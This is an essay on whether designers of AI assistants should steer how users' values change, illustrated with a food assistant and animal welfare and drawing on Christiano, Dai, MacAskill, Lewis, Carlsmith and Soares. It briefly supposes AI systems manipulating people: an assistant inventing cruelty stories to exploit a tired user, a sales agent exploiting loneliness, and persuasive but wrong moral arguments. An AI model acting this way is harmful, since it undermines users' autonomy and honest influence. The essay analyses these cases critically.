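# Whether AI designers should shape how people's values change

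## The question and where it comes from

People's values change over a lifetime. Parents, schools, friends, religions, advertisers and laws have always influenced these changes, and most people give this little thought. AI systems that talk with very large numbers of people now influence them too. Their designers can affect what users come to care about, sometimes on purpose and sometimes only through a system's default behavior. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether designers should do this deliberately, and on what terms.

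An AI assistant with 300 million users will get many questions about food, such as what to cook for six people on Sunday, whether the cheaper eggs are any worse, or how to eat more protein. Animal suffering is relevant to many of these questions, so the assistant's designers have to decide how it handles the subject. It could raise the subject unprompted, for example by adding a line about how farms keep chickens to a recipe for roast chicken. It could give the recipe and discuss farming only with users who ask. Or it could avoid the subject and turn the conversation back to cooking when a user brings it up. If raising the subject unprompted led one user in a thousand to care more about animals than they otherwise would have (a rate chosen purely for illustration), the designers' decision, possibly made in one meeting, would change the values of 300,000 people.

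Most of these users have no view on how their concern for animals should develop, though they may care about animals a great deal. A man can dote on his dog, feel uneasy about veal, and never have asked himself whether he would like such things to move him more or less in ten years. *Indifference* here means this lack of a strong preference about how one's own values will change. Much of the dispute is about what, if anything, such indifference permits designers to do.

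### Values and how they change

A person's *values* are what they care about for its own sake and use to judge options. Values differ from beliefs about facts and from passing wants. Someone who learns that the hens behind a certain brand of eggs never go outside has acquired a belief, and someone who fancies chicken tonight has a want. Someone who counts a hen's pain as a reason in itself not to buy the eggs has a value. The three are easy to confuse from the outside, because a new belief can change what a person buys without changing their values. If an AI assistant mentions how farms keep chickens and a user switches to another brand, the designers cannot tell from the purchase alone whether they have changed what she cares about or only told her something she would have wanted to know.

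Designers face this confusion in practice, since they can most easily observe people's choices. A research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) notes that work on aligning AI with human values tends to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, so that a machine that fits people's preferences counts as one that fits their values. In the case of the food assistant, the two could differ. A user who asks for chicken recipes three times a week shows a steady preference for chicken, but she may also value animal welfare and never have connected the two.

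*Value change* is any lasting change in a person's values, whatever its cause and whether or not it is for the better. *Value drift* is value change that nobody chose and that the person might not endorse on reflection. Suppose the designers of an AI assistant never discuss animals, but train it on ratings from users, who happen to like cheerful answers about food. The assistant becomes breezy about meat, and after some years a number of users have become less troubled by slaughter. Nobody at the company wanted that result, and some of the users might be sorry to learn of it.

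Some writers speak of the "corruption" of values instead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided that word because people assume that anyone using it wants values to stay fixed, and because it suggests a sharper distinction between good and bad changes than anyone knows how to make. Wei Dai, his main opponent in the debate, agreed but thought "drift" had much the same fault. The worry is fair for both words. A person who never changed their mind about anything worth caring about would hardly be a model of good development, though the definition of drift doesn't imply otherwise.

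Anyone who says that a person might not endorse a change on reflection is appealing to a standard other than what that person thinks today. One candidate is the person's *idealised values*, meaning what they would value with full information, enough time and sound reasoning. There may be no single answer, however. A user who read the philosophy of animal ethics and then spent a year on a farm might settle on different values from those she would have reached in the other order, even if she reasoned well throughout. In that case she has no single set of idealised values for designers to consult, and a company that claimed to be steering her towards them would be choosing among several.

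### Designers, controllers and users

*Designers* are the people and companies who decide how an AI system is trained and how it behaves by default. *Users* are the people who talk with it. *Controllers* are those whose wishes the system ultimately serves, who may or may not be its designers. Who controls the food assistant depends on what the company built it to do. If the company built it to put the company's aims first wherever they conflict with a user's, the company is the controller. If the company built it to serve each user faithfully, each user controls their own copy to that extent, although the company still wrote the defaults. A government that took over the system would become its controller without having designed any of it.

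The distinction matters little while an assistant only gives out recipes. It would matter more if AI systems ran large parts of the economy or the state, because many people could then live under these systems without controlling them, and some without ever using them.

### Two questions inside "legitimacy"

Outside influences can change people's values, and some changes strike nearly everyone as worse than others because of how they came about. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* builds on both points, arguing that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems have a growing capacity to affect how values change. It concludes that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent changes that would have been legitimate. The second requirement is easy to overlook, but an assistant that deflects every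 question about slaughterhouses could hold back a change that a user was working towards on her own.

But calling a change in values "legitimate" can mean that it came about in an acceptable way or that whoever caused it had the standing to do so. A change can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Suppose the food assistant mentions farming accurately and unemotionally, answers objections honestly, and drops the subject when asked. A user thinks it over for some months and comes to care about chickens. It is hard to find fault with how her values changed. But someone could approve of every such conversation and still object to the company's decision to promote this cause, out of all those its users might take up, to several hundred million people at once when none of them had authorized it to do so.

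The reverse also happens, as when a user asks the assistant to help him care more about animals, and it invents stories of cruelty and brings them up late at night, when he is tired and low. He did give the assistant permission to change how much he cares, but the way it used that permission was still unacceptable. Similarly, most people accept that parents may shape their children's values, but hardly anyone thinks this entitles them to use terror.

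We can separate these questions using two terms. A *legitimate value change* is one that came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the resulting values are good. *Authority* is an influencer's standing to influence other people's values on terms they have reason to accept. Knowing that a change was legitimate in this narrow sense tells us little about whether the company had authority, and the resulting values may be good or bad whether or not it did.

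### The exchange of 2018

This form of the question, which centres on indifference, came up in November 2018, when readers discussed Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) at length on an online forum. Christiano had first published the essay that April, and it appeared again on the forum in the autumn. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition depends only on the AI's motive, so an AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned AI would also try to clarify the operator's preferences in the way the operator wants, so it would weigh the importance of a decision against the annoyance of a question. Christiano treated working out what it is right to want as a separate problem.

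If an ordinary user of the food assistant were in the operator's place, she would have no idea what she wanted the assistant to do about her future concern for animals, and she might find the question strange if it asked. An assistant trying to do what she wants would therefore get very little guidance, and whatever it did would be based on something other than her wishes.

Dai, a regular participant in such debates, objected that the narrow definition left out problems he considered urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He thought even an aligned AI might unintentionally corrupt human values. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or invent things that some part of their motivation could not resist. It might also try to help but produce moral arguments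 that were wrong and extremely persuasive.

Christiano agreed that the problem was real, though he preferred to say that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how. He ranked it below alignment. He roughly estimated that AI had a better than one in three chance of being solidly superhuman within twenty years as people experience them, and that in those cases alignment failures would lose perhaps a fifth of the future's value. That comes to about 0.3 per cent a year. He thought trying to influence society's values in other ways was maybe ten times less cost-effective.

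Dai accepted neither the framing nor the ranking. He pointed out that mathematicians want their mathematical beliefs to be true, and would not normally say they have preferences about how those beliefs evolve. If there are also truths about what people ought to value, a person can be mistaken about how their own values should develop, and an AI that only followed their preferences could help them go wrong. Christiano did not think the choice of framing made the problem any easier, since a person can also be mistaken about their own preferences. Dai considered the danger of well-motivated AI corrupting human values as great as the danger of badly motivated AI, and put both above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within the same period. He added that he was not sure how to argue this with Christiano. Neither man had data behind his numbers, so they are best read as a record of how far the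 two disagreed.

In his next reply, Christiano said he thought people who care about drift already have a tolerable idea of how to prevent it, provided that their AI is aligned. For example, they could let someone reflect in seclusion, away from competitive pressure, and take charge of their resources only after maturing. He saw the basic difficulty as indifference, because "most people just don't care about averting drift at all" and aren't inclined to think carefully about how their preferences evolve. He offered this as an impression and cited no survey. It plausibly describes the food assistant's users, but it doesn't distinguish people who have considered drift and don't mind it from people who have never thought about it, and those cases may be quite different.

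Dai asked how Christiano could estimate the loss to be so low if carelessness was so widespread. Christiano replied that his factor of ten referred to the cost-effectiveness of the work. Research on a problem tends to achieve less if people do not care about it, presumably because few of them will use the results, though advocacy might achieve more. Dai objected that indifference seems to give AI designers an opening to influence how people's values evolve, which makes learning to do that properly at least as worthwhile.

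Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that influence over some aspect of the future becomes more attractive when other people care less about it, and that it might come through a technology they accept as a default or through an explicit trade. He called the attempt a reasonable way to make the future better, but warned that some of it is somewhat *zero-sum*, meaning that one side gains only what another loses. He still disagreed with Dai about whether indifference raises or lowers the value of research, but suspected that they were holding different things constant and did not pursue the point. He was judging what would do some good, and left open whether designers would have the authority to act on it.

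Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, then asked whose values the two of them were discussing. He thought value change could be good in people who live in a world that AI manages, but very questionable in the people who control the AI.

### Four positions

One answer is that designers should deliberately help people's values develop well, including the values of people who haven't said whether they want this. A second is that designers should not steer users' values at all, however good the intended direction. A third, more procedural answer is that designers should protect the conditions under which people form and revise their own values, and leave open where that leads. A fourth, which follows Nesov, is that an AI's controllers, the people whose wishes it ultimately serves, should keep their own values fixed, whatever happens to everyone else's. Someone could hold the fourth view together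 with any one of the other three.

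## The case for designers guiding how values change

Dai's remark that indifference gives designers an opening is part of a larger argument. He argued that people's values will change whatever designers do, and that most people have only weak preferences about the direction, which leaves it open. Designers are few, and Dai thought someone in his position could persuade them to build AIs that help users develop good values much more easily than he could persuade every user to want such help. Research into guiding value change well should therefore have high returns, or at least returns not obviously lower than if people cared more. This argument concerns how much good the research would do, and doesn't settle whether weak preferences also give designers permission to guide people's values.

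Hardly anyone disputes that values will change, but the claim about weak preferences is less secure. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider how people would respond if advanced AI could help them reflect on what is good for as long as they liked. They suspect that most people today would find the idea confusing, expect their present views to survive the process, or see their idealised self as an alien creature. Like Christiano, they offer this as an impression. It complicates Dai's argument. A woman who would hate to become the person that years of reflection would make her has a preference about how her values change, and guidance towards her idealised values would go against it.

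Designers can guide how values change only if they have some choice over how their AIs behave. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, argue that an AI's stable dispositions in ethically significant situations will have a large effect on society, and they treat the possibility that designers have no such choice as the main objection to their view. Competition might push every company towards whatever sells, and users might override whatever designers still control with instructions. MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow the choice considerably, but doubt that they settle it. There may be only a handful of leading companies, and the leading chatbots already differ in character. Users also often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI whom to vote for may have only weak views on the candidates and on how to think the question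 through, and would be content with many kinds of answer. He might be mildly annoyed if the AI encouraged him to reflect on his values, but he would be unlikely to switch to another AI because of it. What people get used to now may also shape what they expect from later systems.

On this account, because users are indifferent, designers can choose the direction of change without losing business. But a company that used this freedom to sell more chicken would meet no more resistance. The stakes in a single conversation are modest, but MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that everyday effects on how people reason and reflect morally add up to something very important.

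### Three things designers could build

Dai had three kinds of help in mind, and they require designers to know very different amounts about morality.

An AI could help its users' values develop in a positive way. For example, a food assistant might try to bring its users to care more about animals, and its designers would need a view about which values are better. An AI could also help users find out what they really value. A few good questions might show a user who keeps asking for chicken recipes that she also cares about animal welfare. Designers would then need a way to tell what she would value on reflection, but not a view of their own about how chickens should be treated. Finally, an AI could protect its users' values from manipulation by other AIs, for instance by pointing out that a meat company's sales agent has begun to exploit a user's loneliness. For that, designers need only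 an account of what counts as manipulation, although this is still hard to give.

Dai's point about protection was mainly that people who care only a little about keeping their values safe from others will accept protection only if it takes little effort. A user who mildly dislikes the idea of an AI influencing him won't spend an evening adjusting filters, but he may well leave one running if it is on by default. Someone could support all of this and still think that designers should not try to improve anyone's values.

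Recent proposals from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mostly fall between helping people find out what they value and improving them. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* offers draft wording for the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. It describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker" that helps users see alternatives they have missed. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* adds that an AI should sometimes raise an important ethical consideration that the person has overlooked, without applying pressure. It reports that leading models did this less often in tests than its author would have liked. The food assistant might then mention how farms keep hens when a user asks which eggs to buy, and drop the matter if the user moves on. Even for an intervention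 this mild, somebody has to decide which considerations are important.

### The argument from drift

Christiano ranked the problem well below alignment, but he made a fuller case than Dai did for worrying about it. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. The values people pursue may be very sensitive to changes in their environment.
2. If so, values could shift quickly, perhaps far enough within one generation to halve the value of what people go on to achieve.
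3. AI may speed up the changes that cause drift far more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent drift. Christiano called this plausible and put it at perhaps 50 per cent.
4. People with a good understanding of drift might use it, and it might make a large difference to how well they prevent it.
5. Present understanding may be poor, and research could make it much better.

If all this holds, how well people understand value drift when advanced AI arrives matters a great deal, because several generations' worth of change could happen before new research catches up.

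An obvious reply to the first two steps is that values have always changed with circumstances, and few people today regret it. Christiano gave three possible answers. Perhaps the earlier changes were also a loss, because we mostly care about our own particular values. Perhaps human values withstand the kinds of shift that occur in nature but are much less robust to new ones. For example, people have long experience of famine, migration and unfamiliar neighbours, but almost none of a companion that always agrees with them. Or perhaps we should accept ordinary variation, because we benefited from it ourselves, but not every new kind.

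Christiano also noted that the story depends on several uncertain claims all being true. Suppose, for illustration, that a generation of drift would halve the value of the future, that there is a 50 per cent chance of AI speeding up drift in the way he described, and that the three remaining steps each have an even chance. The expected loss is then about 3 per cent. That would still be enormous if the whole future is at stake, but it is far below the 25 per cent that someone would get by treating the three remaining steps as certain. Christiano had doubts about how much there was left to learn and how many people would use it, which mostly concerned the last two steps.

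Dai and Christiano estimated different things. Dai put the chance that well-motivated AI will corrupt human values on the scale of an existential catastrophe at more than 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrives in the period they were discussing. Christiano's factor of ten compares how much good extra work would do on two problems. Someone could accept both estimates, since a risk can be very large and also very hard to reduce.

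Dai and Christiano also disagreed less in practice than they did on the numbers. Dai counted about twenty full-time researchers on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values. He proposed a rule of thumb that the number of people working on a risk should be proportional to its size, so even a risk ten times smaller deserved at least two. Christiano, the sceptic, was happy with a ratio of ten to one, which meant that two people should have been working on the corruption of values. These head counts are long out of date, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

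However, the argument from drift supports less than Dai wanted. It gives designers a good reason to study value change and to protect people from some of it. But a designer who accepted every step of the argument could respond by slowing change down, or by giving people ways to keep the values they have. Anyone who wants designers to improve people's values has to show that the values people have now aren't good enough.

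### The argument from moral progress

Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls this a moral catastrophe and attributes it to people's moral beliefs rather than to a shortage of resources. Often the wrong wasn't obvious, even to the victims. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation with no such wrongs left to discover. MacAskill thinks we live in a moral catastrophe too, and points above all to animal farming, which may cause enough suffering to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

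He tries to show that this conclusion doesn't depend on his own values. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists see widespread loss of species, and socialists see extreme inequality. All of them think the world falls far short of what it could be. That agreement among people who otherwise agree on little helps to establish that something is badly wrong with present values. But it is hard to act on, because the same people would want designers to change values in opposite ways.

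MacAskill thinks the matter is urgent because of how much value is at stake. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century and, if it survives, will achieve a future only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, with the risks to survival unchanged, would add 72 per cent, or thirty-six times as much. These inputs are close to MacAskill's own views, but he has no way of measuring them, and he thinks the best argument against his approach is that people may not be able to do much to improve the long-run future. An AI that fixed values close to today's in place could forfeit most of the larger gain. According to an essay in Forethought's newsletter, such *lock-in*, in which one set of values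 becomes permanent or very hard to change, would probably lose almost all possible value.

Forethought's essay on convergence gives several reasons to doubt that moral progress will continue without help from designers. People today judge the past by their own values, so history would look like progress to them wherever it had led. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because trade and the fear of war rewarded conformity, and these causes may not last once AI does most of the work. Some things have also become worse by the standards of many who believe in progress. Factory farming, for example, didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

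These doubts weaken both the argument from moral progress and the complacent reply to it. If past improvement is partly an illusion of perspective, our confidence that earlier values were wrong partly comes from the same illusion. I don't think this will lead many people to give up the judgement that slavery was wrong, but they might reasonably trust their views about newer questions less.

### Widening moral concern

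Slaves, women and workers won better treatment partly by demanding it. Chickens cannot organise or strike, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. If much of past progress depended on the victims speaking up, it may not extend to victims who are unable to do so.

In 2018, Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the think tank Sentience Institute, had built a strategy around this problem called *moral circle expansion*, which means increasing people's concern for sentient beings who now receive little of it. Anthis thought that a future civilization could contain vast numbers of such beings and might use them for labour, experiments or entertainment. He worried especially about beings whose sentience is hard to recognise, such as a sentient program that mines asteroids and has no face to show distress. Aligning AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't protect these beings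 if the designers didn't care about them.

Anthis compared this work with alignment research and tentatively preferred it. He expected it to stay neglected, because people have a selfish interest in AI that obeys them but little in the welfare of strange minds. He knew of only one organisation, his own, explicitly devoted to widening moral concern for the sake of the far future. He also thought the work urgent, because designers might one day lock in an AI's values and make later moral change much harder. He conceded that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and called this the most compelling argument on the other side. Dai's proposal, if it worked, would reduce that difficulty, because a few designers could reach the public through an assistant it already uses, whereas Anthis was thinking of advocates who must win the public over.

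He also answered the objection that spreading one's values is uncooperative. Nobody he spoke to had ever said they liked having a small moral circle. He took this to show that narrow concern is usually a casual value, which people are happy to change, unlike their religion or their devotion to their family. This may be the most promising case for guidance, since the value matters a great deal to others but not much to the person who holds it. But his evidence came from conversations about the idea in general. A farmer or a keen cook might agree that wider concern is good, then object strongly on learning what he would have to give up.

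### Whether designers could know which way to push

*Better Futures* gives a reason to be cautious even about encouraging concern for more kinds of minds, which may look safe to designers who are unsure of everything else. If digital beings received full rights, including the vote, they might soon outnumber humans and control most of society. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important could regard this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. So designers who brought their users to care about all possible minds could be making a grave mistake, and they wouldn't find out by asking the users, who would by then agree with them.

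Defenders of guidance can point out that it takes just as much luck for values to drift somewhere good, because neither advertisers nor ratings are an especially good guide to what is worth caring about. That is true, but many separate influences tend to go wrong in different ways, and people can compare the results. A mistake in one company's defaults reaches hundreds of millions of people, and there may be few unexposed people left for comparison.

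Designers could reduce the danger by limiting guidance to matters on which people agree. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* takes this approach in reply to the worry that companies would gain too much influence. It holds that an AI's drives to benefit society should be uncontroversial, so an AI would not go out of its way to expand or restrict access to abortion. It suggests that designers could use users' collective preferences to decide what qualifies. This rule makes guidance much easier to accept, but it also gives up most of the benefit claimed in the argument from moral progress. An assistant that followed it in a slaveholding society in 1750 would have said nothing against slavery, and one that followed it today might have to say nothing about the treatment of chickens.

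MacAskill thinks people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best feasible future would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He wants society to aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a condition from which it could find its own way to a very good future, with many moral views flourishing and major decisions resulting from careful reflection. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Designers could similarly publish a date on which each of their defaults would lapse. This would help only if the people reviewing a default could still see what was wrong with it, which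 is doubtful if the default has already changed their values.

At this point, the case for guidance supports helping people reflect well much more than it supports choosing their conclusions. MacAskill hasn't given up steering altogether, since the same essay counts work on giving AI good values and on keeping it under control as ways of steering the future. But his argument gives very little support to a company that wants its users to hold a particular view about eggs.

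### With and without moral truths

If there are truths about what people ought to value, as Dai thought possible, designers who knew them could do a great deal of good. Dai imagined a user who asks an AI to help him discover his true values by some method, such as reading a single preacher for a month. If there are no moral truths, Dai thought, the AI can only check that the user really wants this. But if there are, and the AI understands how people come to know them, it could predict that the method would lead him astray and warn him or refuse.

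The existence of moral truths would not make people welcome guidance, though. Forethought's essay on convergence argues that the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird and even alien. If believing a moral claim necessarily motivates people to act on it, they may prefer not to learn claims that would require sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the claim without changing how they act. Designers would also have to recognise the truth when their AI produced it, and a company might easily mistake an alien moral conclusion for a bug.

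Now suppose there are no such truths, but each person has idealised values of their own. Guidance can still succeed or fail, but it has a separate target for each user. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who came to believe that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best. A default that made everyone care more about animals would then be right for some users and wrong for others, so Dai's second proposal, to help each user find out what she values, fits this case better. But what the assistant shows her first might partly determine what she discovers.

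If there are neither moral truths nor idealised values, designers can't be right about which values people should hold. They can still want other people to care about animals and try to bring that about, but this is moral advocacy, and its success will depend on what rival advocates do. Anthis was comfortable with something like this. He doubted that humanity's descendants would find mind-independent moral facts, and he didn't expect to care much if they did, since he wouldn't feel compelled to create suffering even if the correct morality demanded it. His position is coherent, but it gives a user who disagrees with him no reason to accept his guidance. Protection from manipulation is easier to justify, because it requires only the user's present wish that others leave her values alone.

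Christiano doubted that any of this would make much difference to someone building an AI. He thought that caring about what is truly good is much the same as caring about what a user would want on reflection, and that the important difference is between these and caring only about what the user wants at the moment. This seems about right for a single user, since either aim gives an assistant reason to look beyond the user's immediate wants. It is less convincing when designers choose one default for 300 million people. That default could be right for all of them if there are moral truths, or if everyone's idealised values agree on the point, but so far nobody has shown that they do.

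## The case against designers guiding how values change

Many people would object if a company tried to make its users care more about hens. Some would object to anyone having that kind of power, even if the company knew that its users ought to care more. Others would worry about what happens if the company is wrong, or doubt that drifting values are a problem anyone needs to solve. These objections rest on different premises, so a person can hold one and reject the rest. Christiano's complaint that moral advocacy is partly zero-sum is a separate objection about how much such efforts achieve once rivals join in.

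### Power over other people's values

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, gave the objection from power its best-known form in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's growing power over nature is really the power of some people over others. In particular, earlier generations gain power over later ones because they shape the world in which later ones form their values. If one generation learned to control human nature itself, a small group within it would have the power to decide the values of everyone born afterwards. Lewis called this group the *conditioners* and pictured a few hundred of them ruling billions.

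Lewis didn't object to parents and teachers trying to influence the young, as they always have. He believed in an objective moral order, which he called the *Tao* and thought cultures everywhere had recognised. A teacher who believes in it passes on values that bind teacher and pupil alike. The conditioners would see conscience as something they manufacture, so they couldn't consult it when deciding which conscience to give people. Lewis expected them to fall back on their own impulses, chiefly the desire for pleasure. He compared the traditional teacher to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioner to a poultry-keeper who makes birds one way or another for purposes the birds know nothing about.

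The comparison fits the food assistant uncomfortably well. One designer might believe that the suffering of hens matters and want users to see this too. Another might have found that users who worry about animals keep their subscriptions longer. Either could have the assistant add the same sentence about cages to a recipe. On Lewis's view, only the second would be treating the user as poultry, but the user couldn't tell which designer was responsible.

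The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Lewis at length in his essay *On the abolition of man* because he thinks some people alive today could end up in roughly the conditioners' position. People who discuss AI alignment tend to treat values as natural phenomena that engineers can understand and alter, and many of them doubt that any objective morality exists. Even if everyone alive voted on the values of the future, they would be far fewer than the people affected.

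Carlsmith thinks Lewis has a real concern if *moral realism*, the view that there are objective moral truths, is correct. Conditioners who denied these truths might do terrible things. Even if they happened to do right, they would be imposing their own wills instead of answering to a standard they shared with the people they influenced. But if realism is false, Carlsmith thinks the argument applies to far too many kinds of influence. Lewis describes a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. Without objective moral truths, that father would be conditioning his son whatever he taught, because any lesson would come from his own preferences. The same would be true of friends and artists. Lewis's warning that all such influence would then be tyranny gives readers a reason to hope that realism is true, but it isn't evidence for realism.

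Carlsmith doubts that people can always limit themselves to influence that others would endorse from their own point of view. A small child has no settled outlook for a parent to respect, and adults remain partly unformed too. A user who has never asked herself how much animals should matter to her may have no settled outlook on that question.

Carlsmith also accuses Lewis of conflating two ways of affecting future values, creating people who will have certain values and changing the values of people who already exist. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty. Creating Bob overrides nobody's wishes, but if Alice already existed, breaking into her house while she slept and altering her brain would override hers. Bob's creator may foresee what he will choose, but that doesn't make Bob less free, since he can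 still think as long as he likes and nobody forces him. This is a good reply to Lewis about remote generations. It does little to defend the designers of an assistant, because their 300 million users already exist and, like Alice, have wishes that could be overridden.

Several of Lewis's concerns don't depend on the Tao. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people consent to an interaction that may change their values, whether they understand what it involves, and whether they can leave. He also cares about the method, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by rewiring his brain. Even if there were moral truths, this wouldn't change much, because knowing them wouldn't entitle anyone to brainwash other people into accepting them.

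Carlsmith allows an exception for defence. If the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children is to shoot him with a dart that permanently makes him kind, Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to do so. His reason is that the man is about to commit murder, so the exception would not cover a peaceful neighbour with an odd passion for paperclips. People who think hens have rights might stretch the exception to cover anyone about to kill one for food. The exception is therefore less decisive than it seems when people disagree about who counts as a victim.

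A user has little to complain about if she knows that her assistant will raise animal welfare and can tell it to stop, but she does have a complaint if it follows an undisclosed policy of making her care about hens, even if everything it says is true. The concentration of power is also still a problem. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. This looks like tyranny even though the dictator need not alter anyone's mind against their will. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should leave future values alone, partly because doing so would leave those values to chance and to anyone still trying to influence them.

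### Leaving no fingerprints

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) in reply to people who asked whether a small group should ever have so much control over humanity's future. He expected that some such group would have to use powerful AI to stop others from destroying the world with it. But he thought the group was morally obliged not to decide directly how the future goes. He thought it should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth, so that the future can be "great on its own terms".

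Soares and MacAskill both start from the premise that moral progress is real and unfinished. Soares argues that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals in place two thousand years ago, and he sees no reason to think that fixing ours would be different. He adds that a group that had removed the danger would have no need to hurry. MacAskill uses the same premise to argue for improving people's values. The premise can support both conclusions, but a designer who is sure that present values are flawed has to accept that his own are flawed too.

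A commenter on the post asked what "its own terms" could mean. Another commenter, defending Soares, answered that the present is good on its own terms and not on Rome's, because the Romans were unable to lock in their values. The first commenter replied that the present can't care about anything, so the standard has to come from somebody's values. The critic argued that there are many procedures for letting values evolve, most of them bad, and that whoever picks one influences the result. This didn't trouble the critic, who mainly wanted Soares to stop writing as though a neutral procedure existed.

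The defender said that the aim was to avoid favouring the operator's present values over other people's, or over what everyone might come to value later, and that nobody had meant a future with no basis in human values. The defender also expected people who reflected to agree on issues like slavery and to differ mostly on things like ice cream, where each person can choose for themselves. Soares's claim that it shouldn't matter who is in the group if it does its job properly depends on this expectation.

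In another essay from the same series, Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups closely resemble each other in ordinary life, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians would seek an empty one.

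One of the critic's examples is closer to the case of the food assistant. Someone can learn everything there is to know about fish and still be unsure whether to care about their suffering, whereas someone unsure of the rules of chess can look them up. The same is probably true of hens as of fish. A company that let its users settle the question by reflecting on it would still have to decide what the assistant showed them, in what order, and when they had reflected enough.

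The critic seems to be right about neutrality, but the case for restraint doesn't depend on it. If the Romans had passed on a practice of open debate, that would still have been a Roman choice, but later generations could have used it to reject Roman slavery, which they couldn't have done if the Romans had made slavery permanent. Soares therefore gives designers a strong reason to avoid influence that later people can't undo, but a much weaker reason to avoid a remark about cages that next year's assistant may contradict.

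### Making the same mistake everywhere

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) suggests a reason to worry even about influence that people could later reverse. Mill thought people can be wrong about how to live, and that they learn which ways of living are worthwhile partly by seeing others try different ones. He therefore wanted society to leave room for "experiments in living". One company's AI defaults could limit this learning by reaching so many people that few are left unexposed for comparison.

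Competing companies would reduce this danger if their systems made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this for predictions by asking older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. If three sources have equally variable errors, and the correlation between each pair is *r*, averaging their answers multiplies the error variance by (1 + 2*r*)/3. This would cut the variance to a third if the errors were independent, but a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 85 per cent of it, so asking all three models is hardly better than asking one.

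That correlation needs careful interpretation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, and a batch of surprising outcomes would make almost any sensible forecasters err together. Mill's point is more pressing for values than for predictions, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right, while no comparable event will expose a mistaken value judgment about hens.

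Models that agree with one another don't necessarily make people agree. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasters' predictions moved towards the models' answers, but he found no significant influence from the models once he accounted for how far the forecasters had moved towards the truth. His test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the models had no influence.

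The evidence is clearer for what people write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays that took no side were nearly 70 per cent more common among heavy users, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more. In a separate test, three models revised 86 student essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. Both studies measured writing rather than beliefs, but people learn about other ways of thinking largely from what others write. If that writing grows more alike, the comparisons Mill wanted become harder to make.

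The best evidence so far doesn't show that talking with AI makes people's opinions more alike. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models, most of them about policy proposals and a control group about travel. After policy conversations averaging ten minutes, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a 0–10 scale, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. In earlier polls where people debated the same proposals with one another, the standard deviation fell by 0.13.

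But the six models also shifted opinions in strikingly similar ways, and a population can move together without becoming more uniform. If everyone's concern for hens rose by one point out of ten, the spread would stay the same, and everyone might be one point further from the truth. A study that finds no loss of variety therefore hasn't ruled out a shared mistake. (Hewitt and colleagues found that the shifts tended to match those in the earlier polls, which gives some reason to think that these particular ones weren't mistakes.)

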